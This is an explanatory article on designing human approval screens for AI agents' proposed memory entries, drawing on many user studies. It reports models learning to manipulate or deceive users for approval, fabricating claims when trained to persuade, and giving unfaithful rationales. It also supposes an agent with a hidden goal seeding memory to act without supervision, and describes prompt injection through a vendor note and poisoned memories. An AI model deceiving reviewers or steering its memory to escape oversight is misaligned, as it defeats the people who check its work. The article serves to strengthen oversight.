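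Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between feedback from hired annotators, which standard training uses, and feedback from users. They accept that products trained on user feedback have learned to mislead people. Memory approvals also come from users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found in an experiment with simulated users that models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. If agents learned to mislead only careless reviewers, a developer who tested the rationales on careful reviewers would find nothing wrong.

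Some of the misleading language that training encourages is literally true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. On a marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). The line about faster deployments would count as paltering if an agent chose it to get a doubtful preference approved.

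Approval feedback can change the memory entry as well as the rationale. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people prefer answers that match their own premises, a reward model can learn to reward agreement for its own sake. An agent might similarly learn to store "User values fast releases" because people like reading that about themselves.

In the most recent experiment, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, with another language model as the juror. The only substantial reward was for raising the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. Against a sceptical juror, the smaller model's average gain rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, while fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.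 Legitimate tactics such as logical argument also tended to go with larger gains, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. A penalty for misleading tactics cut their use by more than half but also made the gains in persuasion much smaller. Human jurors might have been harder or easier to fool than the model juror.

### Feedback based on correct decisions

A developer can avoid much of this by rewarding rationales that lead reviewers to the right decision, whether approval or rejection. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, using a task in which people judged whether a human or an AI had written a short text. The explanations pointed out features to look for without giving a verdict.

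The researchers trained one set of explanations on 18,891 human choices between pairs of explanations. For a second set, they used 21,263 real decisions to build a model of how people respond, then rewarded explanations that made a correct decision more likely. They tested these and several other versions on 1,277 people. People decided correctly 50.2% of the time without an explanation and 63.8% of the time with explanations trained on correct decisions. The other methods, including training on preferences, reached at most 55.2%. Based on the estimated rates, d′, which measures how well people can tell the texts apart, rose from about zero to about 0.7.

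Simulated decisions didn't work nearly as well as human ones. A language model playing a participant was right 76.4% of the time with the original explanations, while real people were right 51.3% of the time. A developer who used a model in place of human reviewers might therefore reward rationales that help only the model.

For memory, this kind of training needs entries independently known to be right or wrong, such as those from invented conversations with a known right answer. The reward also has to reflect the harm of each error. In the table above, overall accuracy is clearly higher with fewer errors than with rationales that make only the wrong entries more persuasive. But the earlier rationale, which made correct entries more persuasive too, gave 83% accuracy, slightly above the 82.5% from halving the errors. Counting a stored wrong entry as twice as bad as a rejected correct one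 would put halving the errors ahead.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A stated reason is faithful if it describes what led the model to its output. A reviewer can check an entry without a faithful rationale, but faithfulness matters when someone reads the rationale to learn why the agent proposed the entry.

Researchers have doubted such accounts since at least 2023. Shu and colleagues cite a paper from that year by Turpin and others, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, about unfaithful explanations in models' step-by-step reasoning. In the trial experiment, Wei and colleagues gave some models definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics. The models' written reasoning showed they could identify the prohibited tactics, but they still used them in their arguments to the juror. The evidence is selected examples from small models, so it can't establish how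 often a current agent's memory rationales are unfaithful.

Asking the agent whether its entry is true may not produce a reliable answer. Wei and colleagues showed models their own fabricated claims next to the evidence and asked whether each claim was accurate. On the same set of claims, models did worse the longer they had trained for persuasion, and worse still when asked in the middle of the trial. Some of the fabrication was therefore probably not deliberate. Further training made the models almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they used about as many misleading tactics as before.

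### Deceptive explanations and models that argue back

Misleading explanations can change what people believe. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated the truth of headlines or trivia on a five-point scale and could revise each rating after feedback from an AI. When the AI wrongly labelled a false headline as true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones did, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were no less susceptible.

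The researchers had told GPT-3 to argue for the wrong answer and had filtered the results for quality, so the study doesn't show how often a model would write such explanations unprompted. It also found that explanations for false headlines were less convincing when the conclusion didn't follow from them. The staging rationale's conclusion doesn't follow either, and some developers would notice. Training on approval would then favour rationales in which the faulty reasoning is harder to see.

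Newer models can do this too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. People weren't inherently more open to accurate arguments than to misleading ones. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. An accuracy instruction would probably weaken the staging rationale less, because that rationale is already accurate.

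A reviewer who distrusts a rationale may ask the agent to defend it. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied such exchanges in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, which is summarised in Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. Seventy-two consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion, and it answered further questions with a still wider range of arguments.

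Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which may be the larger group that the 72 came from. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to stand by its recommendation. Other models have the opposite problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites several studies in which models changed their position when pressed with arguments.

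A reviewer therefore learns little about an entry from whether the agent defends it or backs down. If a developer asks "Do I really prefer that?", the agent could respond with a longer argument or an instant apology. Asking for the original message is more useful, because the developer can judge it without the agent's help.

### When past approvals decide

Memorywire, the proposed format for agent memory, can use a reviewer's past approvals to approve new entries automatically. Its reference screen has an optional feature that tracks which patterns a reviewer always approves or always rejects. Munirathinam explains that the feature approves a pattern automatically after a set number of consistent decisions and logs each automatic decision. This saves the reviewer from confirming the same harmless kind of entry every day.

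It can also make an early bias permanent. Suppose the feature takes over after five approvals in a row, and the reviewer decides on each entry independently. If the reviewer approves 76% of entries, the first five all pass about 25% of the time. At the 86% approval rate that the rationale produced, they all pass about 46% of the time. Once the feature takes over, the wrong-approval rate for that pattern becomes 100%, even if the reviewer has grown more sceptical.

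In the 100-entry example, the rationale led the reviewer to store 11.4 of the 20 wrong entries, and automatic approval would store all 20. If the developer counted automatic approvals as feedback, the agent would get credit for entries that nobody had read. The developer can prevent this by checking the log for automatic approvals and excluding them.

### Error, learned persuasion and hidden goals

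A reviewer who sees the proposed memory "User prefers to skip staging tests" with a rationale about faster deployments can't tell from the text why the agent wrote it. The agent may have misread the user's message, or it may have learned from feedback that such rationales get approved. It may also be pursuing a goal of its own that the memory would help it reach in a later session.

| Origin of the entry | Evidence | Can the source passage expose it? |
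|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Strong: several memory systems stored suggestions that users had ignored as facts | Usually |
| Persuasion learned without intent | Moderate in other tasks, though partly disputed; none found for memory rationales | Usually, if the reviewer reads it |
| A goal of the agent's own | Theoretical for memory | Not if the entry is true |

Developers can test whether an agent has learned to persuade reviewers by having it write rationales for the same set of wrong memory entries before and after it learns from approvals. If reviewers approve more of those entries afterwards, the rationales have become more misleading, whether or not the agent intended this.

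A hidden goal would be harder to detect because the entry could be true and well cited. For example, an honest agent might propose "User approved the last ten deployments without changes" as a useful fact. But a later session could treat it as a reason to deploy without asking, which would help an agent that can pursue its own goal more easily without supervision. If the logs confirm the entry, checking them would only reassure the reviewer.

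The closest evidence comes from attacks by outsiders. In Munirathinam's test, automatic clean-up failed against instructions hidden in legitimate memories. Memorywire's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. A scanner that looks for suspicious content scored only 0.036 out of 1 across all the kinds of poisoned memory in the test. A careful reviewer might spot a hidden instruction, but the entry about deployments contains nothing false or out of place, so the reviewer would have to consider how later sessions will use it.

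## Showing sources and consequences instead of the agent's argument

An approval screen can quote the original message, show what the entry would change in memory, or state how the agent would act differently in later sessions, instead of presenting the agent's argument for the entry. No published experiment seems to have compared these formats for agent memory, but researchers have tested similar screens for approving an agent's actions and for checking AI answers.

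### Four screens for approving an action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then ask to send it to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request itself gives no sign of trouble, much like the staging entry without its source message.

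Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of every event in time order.

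The fourth screen contained the same facts as the third, but arranged them around a statement of the consequence. In the invoice case, the reviewer read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it. The statement included links to the two events that supported it, and the reviewer had to decide whether this broke the instruction. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the pooled approval rates.

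| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | −0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | −0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | −0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts with a linked consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | −0.19 | 33.2 s |

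With more evidence, people seem to have become better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and more cautious about approving requests. The increase in caution is more certain. Between the first and last screens, c, which measures caution, rose by 0.57, with a margin of error of about 0.27 if every decision was independent. d′, which measures discrimination, rose by 0.52, with a margin of about 0.54. Greater caution alone would have produced a worse trade-off. Someone with the first group's discrimination and the last group's caution would approve about 33% of unsafe requests and only 79% of legitimate ones.

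Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step, from the log to the linked consequence, lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the consequence statement may not have prevented any unsafe approvals. It seemed to save reviewers a few seconds. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

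The agent didn't write the consequence statement. In the design, a trusted recorder logs the agent's tool calls and tracks which files went into which others, without using the agent's account of its work. The statements in the experiment were correct, but a real monitor would sometimes fail. In a separate test, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and gave no clear result on six. When parts of the record were missing, it caught 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident but wrong summary, and they call for a study that deliberately includes some.

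If the same approval rates held for a batch of 80 correct and 20 wrong memory entries, the last screen would keep out about six more wrong entries than the short description, but it would also lead the user to reject about five more correct ones. At 17 extra seconds per decision, the reviewer would spend nearly five more minutes for each additional wrong entry kept out. If only 5% of entries were wrong, that would rise to about 18 minutes, and the screen would be worth using only if storing a wrong entry did more than 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. A chat message takes far less time to read than a 12-step log, so the extra time should be shorter for many memories.

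### Why a reasonable process misled people

A record of the agent's steps is less useful when the agent itself describes them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays a running account of what it does.

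In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that listed three items in a shopping cart when the cart held two.

The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's account. A flowchart showed the steps, a short text cited screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong results as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. Each format was used with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect differences in task difficulty.

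People who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent had worked in a sensible way. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. But an agent can follow a good plan and still carry out one step badly. It may open the right website and look for the right price, then make the price up. A summary of the steps includes the visit and the search but can easily leave out that the price was made up. Readers can't catch that error by asking whether they would have followed the same plan.

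A memory prompt could mislead a developer in this way too. The agent might write, "I read the conversation, found an instruction about staging tests and saved it as a preference." This describes a sensible procedure but leaves out the agent's mistake, which was in how it handled the word "today".

For the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the agent's account and its screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four results with this version and four with the ordinary one. Effect sizes here are Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

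| Outcome | Ordinary account | Redesigned account | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find an error, when people found it | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence after missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each version. The small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from participants accepting more correct results. The new design did not reduce wrong approvals and mainly made people surer of the wrong answers they accepted, although with 12 participants even that estimate is rough.

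Green check marks may be part of the reason. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the marks raised confidence. The researchers made the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's reasoning, so a check mark appeared even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A label such as "Supported by the conversation" on a memory prompt could have the same effect if the agent that proposed the entry also adds the label.

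### Original passages and caution

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared ChatGPT's explanations with source text. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a collection that people had written to be hard to check. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, judged 78% of them correctly.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
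|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) and passages (73%), but people took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with passages. Two-sided explanations reduced overreliance but led to more mistakes when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation would have been right, and they were no better than the passages.

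The row that combines passages and explanation is the most relevant to memory screens. People took slightly longer than with passages alone and were still wrong more than half the time when ChatGPT was wrong. Each group had only 16 people, so the 11-point gap between passages alone and the combination is uncertain. But a designer shouldn't assume that putting the source next to a rationale cancels the rationale's influence.

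A newer study by Irons and colleagues suggests how source text affects reviewers. One group saw the full article, another saw an AI explanation, and a third saw three paragraphs that a search algorithm had picked by matching words to the AI's answer. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, so we can use the reported accuracy and acceptance rates to estimate how often each group approved right and wrong answers.

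| Supporting information | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d′ | c | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 | 45.8 s |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 | 33.0 s |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 | 25.4 s |

By this estimate, the three groups could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but they differed greatly in how readily they approved answers. People who saw the paragraphs approved much less readily than people who saw the explanation.

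For 80 correct and 20 wrong memories, these rates imply that the paragraphs would keep out eight more wrong entries than the explanation but reject 11 more correct ones. The paragraphs would be the better choice if storing a wrong entry did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, as it easily could with the staging entry.

Even small additions to the source can sway the reviewer's decision. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlighted the facts in its answer that came from the question. People checked highlighted answers in about a quarter less time. They accepted 84% of right answers, up from 79%, but caught fewer of the wrong ones, only 55%. If a memory screen highlights "skip the staging tests" inside the developer's message, the reviewer may well miss the word "today", which limits the instruction to one day.

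### Sources that people seldom open

Many products link to the source instead of showing its text, but people rarely follow such links. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google put an AI-written summary above the results, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits.

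Most searches are casual, and nobody had asked these people to verify anything. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked twelve students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even so, the students clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates of the nine. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

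People describe their own habits more favourably. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users. About 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common methods. In separate interviews with eight users, one admitted to skipping the sources when in a rush. The interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links because an excerpt shows which words support the answer, so they don't have to look for them.

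A citation can mislead readers who don't open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) attached relevant or random citations to a chatbot's answers. Even random citations raised people's trust, though trust was lower among people who checked the citations. The experiment didn't measure wrong approvals, but it gives designers a good reason to show a short source excerpt in the memory prompt, since a developer may never click through to a message like "skip the staging tests today, we're late."

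### The staging proposal in four formats

The table applies this evidence to the staging entry. The reading times are rough guesses for one short entry.

| Format and text on the screen | Wrong entries it exposes | Wrong entries it misses | Reading time | Who should generate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale: "This will speed up future deployments." | Those with a visibly faulty reason | Most kinds, including this one | 5 s | The agent |
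| Source passage: "Developer: skip the staging tests today, we're late" | False or too broad | Unwanted or out of date; those that rest on a selective quotation | 5–15 s for a message, minutes for a log | Software that copies the saved conversation |
| Diff: "Always run staging tests before a release" replaced by "User prefers to skip staging tests" | Those that contradict or overwrite an existing entry | False entries on a new subject | 10 s | The memory store |
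| Consequence: "Later sessions in all your projects will skip staging tests unless you ask for them." | Too broad or unwanted | False entries with harmless-looking effects | 10 s | Software for the scope, test runs for the behaviour |

The source passage is the best single format for this entry, but its reliability depends on who selects the text. An agent could accurately quote the developer's words "skip the staging tests" and leave out the rest of the message. Software can prevent this by having the agent only identify the message, then copying all of it from the saved conversation. It should also include the neighbouring messages, in case the developer added "actually, run them after all" a minute later.

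The quotation also needs the speaker's name, because Chen and colleagues found that a memory system may record the agent's own suggestion as a fact about the user. If the agent had offered to skip staging tests for small releases, quoting that offer without a name would make it look like the user's instruction.

A reviewer may need more than one passage to judge a memory. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 entries that memory systems had written from long conversations, and the passages the systems cited for them. Many entries looked unsupported by their citations, but a search of the earlier conversation found support for nearly 60% of these. A reviewer who saw only the cited passage would probably have rejected some good entries. Between 17% and 21% of all the entries remained unsupported after the wider search.

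More quotations can create a different problem, because true statements can together suggest a false conclusion. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence for the move, the job and the connection between them. An agent could accurately quote the developer on two late releases and one skipped test, then conclude that the developer skips tests whenever a release is late, even though no quotation links the skipped test to a late release.

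Having another AI model do this check doesn't yet solve the problem. One verifier that Liu and Zhao tested, given the wider history, accepted 90% of supported memories and 81% of unsupported ones, a d′ of only about 0.4. That figure is approximate because models also labeled which memories were supported.

A diff is most useful when an agent edits an existing entry. Suppose memory contains "Run staging tests, and never skip them for the payment page", and the agent proposes to shorten it to "Run staging tests". The new wording is correct and looks harmless, but the diff shows that the payment page rule was deleted. In Munirathinam's memorywire, the system computes the diff, so the agent can't leave out the deletion.

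A plain text comparison won't catch every conflict. If the agent adds "User prefers to skip staging tests" and leaves the old rule in place further up, the diff shows only the added line, not the contradiction. The memory store would also have to find and display other entries on the same subject. *AgentClick* (2026), which builds review screens for terminal agents, identifies a similar weakness in code diffs. It is hard to tell whether a change is correct without the surrounding text, so its screen lets users open the full file with the change in place.

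Consequence statements are the hardest format to produce for memory. The statement about report.csv mostly described the past, since the raw rows were already in the file and a recorder had logged how they got there. A memory's effects haven't happened yet, so there is no log of them to draw on. Software can reliably state the entry's scope, such as which projects and people it will affect, because that follows from the product's settings. Anything about the agent's future behaviour is a prediction, and if the agent that proposed the entry writes that prediction, the reviewer is again reading the agent's argument.

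The developer could test the prediction by having the agent do the same sample release with and without the entry and comparing the results. Similar comparisons have had mixed success in helping programmers find bugs. *TraceDiff* (2017) shows where a faulty program's behaviour diverges from what it should do. Participants identified 82% of bugs with it and 76% with an ordinary visualiser, but the difference was not significant. In *Understanding Differences among Executions with Variational Traces* (2018), everyone who could see the differences between program runs solved both debugging tasks, a very large improvement over a standard debugger.

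An agent can behave differently on two identical runs, so a memory test would need to repeat each run several times, and it would cover only the situations someone thought to include. The test could run in the background while the entry waits for approval, but it would hardly be worth the computing time for a minor entry, such as one about bullet points.

Telling people clearly what an agent will do also doesn't guarantee that they decide carefully. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Every request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The group that decided on each action separately still approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, and 12 of its 34 members let the agent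 read their recent bank transactions.

Some of them may have wanted the extra help, and Yan separates what the task authorised from what people prefer. That distinction is partly a reason to use consequence statements for memory. A line such as "Your assistant may mention your job search when it drafts emails" helps the user easily recognise an unwanted entry. Consequence statements protect less well against the staging mistake, because a developer who is running late may be relieved to read that later sessions will skip the tests.

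The statement could also include how to reverse the decision. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about agents' permission requests. They recommend making it clearer whether actions can be reversed and making consequential actions easier to review. For a memory, the screen would need to show that the user can delete the entry, but that deleting it won't undo work already done in later sessions because of it, such as a faulty release based on the staging preference.

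A designer can combine formats without adding much reading. For the staging entry, the developer's message and a line about scope would take perhaps 15 seconds to read, and the screen could add a diff only when the entry changes something already in memory. The evidence from Si and colleagues gives little reason to show the agent's rationale as well by default.

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of such a combination. In this system, a coding agent proposes memories, and the developer reviews and edits them and limits each one to a session, a project or personal use. In an experiment with 132 participants, people using MemoSync performed significantly better on programming tasks than people with automatic memory or hand-maintained memory files. On average, their understanding of what the agent should remember also matched its memory most closely. They did more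 checking but didn't report a higher workload.

The experiment tested the whole system, so we can't tell which part of the screen helped. We also can't infer from better task performance how many wrong entries people approved. Unlike most approval screens, Zhang and colleagues' MemoSync reports which memories the agent selects for each turn and lets the developer change the selection. A developer who had hastily approved the staging preference would see it listed at the next release, with a real deployment at stake, and could remove it before the agent skipped the tests again.

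## Delaying the rationale and adding an opposing case

The order of the texts on a memory prompt matters too. If the developer reads "User prefers to skip staging tests" before rereading their own message, they may take the message as confirmation of the entry. Psychologists call this anchoring, where information people get later changes their minds less than it should because they start from what they saw first. A designer can hold back the agent's words until the reviewer has formed a view, or add a second text that argues against storing the entry.

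### What people read first

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether it matters if people read an AI summary before or after customer reviews. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. The 278 participants in the US considered buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. They rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers edited Amazon's text to make a positive and a negative version of each summary.

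In the researchers' model, a summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but by only 0.39 when it came after. Reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two disagreed, people mostly sided with the reviews. Only 23% of attitude ratings stayed the same when conflicting reviews followed a summary, compared with 46% when a conflicting summary followed reviews.

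Some of this may be sensible, because reviews add detail to a summary but a summary adds little for someone who has just read the reviews. The products also had no correct rating, so the experiment can't show that people decide better when they read the reviews first.

In memory review, the original message corresponds to the reviews and the agent's entry to the summary. The result suggests that a developer who reads the original message after the agent's entry can still change their mind. But people who already have an answer often don't look at the original message. Putting it first makes it harder to skip.

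Participants also seemed to underestimate the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, although it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 27%. This comparison is rough because helpfulness and influence are different things. Still, warning reviewers to be sceptical of the agent's wording may not help if they believe they already are.

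*A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025) similarly argues that self-awareness isn't enough to prevent bias in forensic mental health assessments. It recommends structured procedures, including one that controls the order in which an expert sees case information. Scholars commonly advise starting with the most relevant information, though Oberlader, in *Bias is persistent*, notes a lack of studies testing this.

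### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think about the decision. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements with reasons and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

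In two ordinary designs, the advice appeared immediately. In three forcing designs, people answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or clicked a button if they wanted to see it.

| Result for finding the right ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
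| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter but hardly changed overall accuracy, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. For every 100 suggestions, forcing prevented nearly five mistakes and caused nearly four. It could still be worthwhile for approving memories, because storing a wrong entry often does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

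People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its approval screen by user ratings might therefore drop the one that helps people catch the most errors. Forcing also seemed to help some people more than others. On a stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement ingredient, only people who enjoy mental effort improved significantly.

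The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so this experiment doesn't show whether a delay works better than a button. The button in the experiment hid the AI's whole suggestion, but on a memory prompt it could hide only the rationale, because the reviewer has to see the entry before approving it.

Another weakness of showing the rationale only on request is that the reviewers who open it will probably be those with doubts, and it can persuade them to drop a sound objection. Reviewers may not learn to use the button better with practice, because developers seldom find out which memories were wrong. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people can adjust to an assistant's reliability when they find out the right answers, but not otherwise.

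### Questions about the agent's assumptions

Instead of delaying the agent's text, a screen can show a question about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with AI execution plans, which list the steps an AI proposes to follow. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and final drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans and carried it into the corresponding drafts.

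One group answered a question about what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

| Group | People | Adjusted accuracy, as published |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 60 | 52% |
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% |
| What if | 50 | 58% |
| Both | 59 | 42% |

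These figures, from the paper's appendix, rank the assumptions group last, but the main results rank it first for accuracy and report that it relied least on faulty plans. Most likely, the statistical model counted mistakes as successes. If so, the true figures would be 67% for assumptions, 58% for both, 48% for no question and 42% for "what if", which matches the order in the main results. The same error would explain why the model also reverses the main finding about which tasks were harder.

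The benefit of asking any question is uncertain. In the main comparisons, people who considered assumptions accepted significantly fewer faulty plans than people who considered what-if scenarios, but no group differed significantly from the control group after correction for multiple tests. The what-if question may have made people's decisions slightly worse. Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but they didn't lead to better decisions than the assumptions question alone.

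Asking the developer what the agent assumed would suit the staging entry well, because the developer could answer "that I meant every release". The agent shouldn't write the answer options, however, because if it overlooked the word "today", it may not offer that assumption as a choice. A fixed question such as "Just this time, or from now on?" avoids this problem and takes a second to read.

Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort. The paper also cites a study in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. Giving people something they can check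 therefore works better than holding information back.

### A single advocate or a debate

A rationale gives the case for only one side. AI oversight researchers study a similar arrangement called consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, whether or not it is correct, and a person asks questions before deciding. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers. Advocates of debate hope that a false claim will be harder to defend when an opponent can expose it.

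*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both debate and a lone advocate on questions about science-fiction stories. The models could read the story but the human judges couldn't, although software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. In further tests, AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advocates did. An opponent may therefore become more valuable if developers train agents on approvals, since that training could make the agents more persuasive.

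Even a single AI advocate can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that, in text conversations about British policy, AI moved people's views 8.2 points further on a 100-point scale than ordinary people did, and 5.6 points further than people selected through a persuasion tournament.

Two newer experiments recorded people's answers before and after the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about Covid-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments instead, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

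| Task for human judges | Single advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories (60% correct without help) | 78% | 88% |
| Covid-19 claims, before and after | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Scientific and technological developments, before and after | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate did better each time, but the most recent result is not decisive. The debate group started ten points lower, and 57.6% is not far above guessing. The final gap between debate and the single advocate was about nine points, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

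The Covid-19 experiment also shows that giving a first answer may do little to protect people from wrong advice. Judges recorded their answers before the conversation began, as a cognitive forcing design would require. Based on the published breakdown, they ended up agreeing with the lone adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. About half of those whose first answer was correct gave it up when the adviser argued against it.

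### When an opponent doesn't help

Debate seems to work best when the models have information that the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues report that earlier experiments without this advantage didn't consistently find debate better than letting judges answer directly. A developer reviewing a memory of their own staging preference already knows what they meant, so a debate about it would mostly waste their time. Debate could help more with a lesson from a long agent run. If the agent claims that clearing the cache fixed an upload, an opponent with access to the log could point out that the network recovered a minute earlier.

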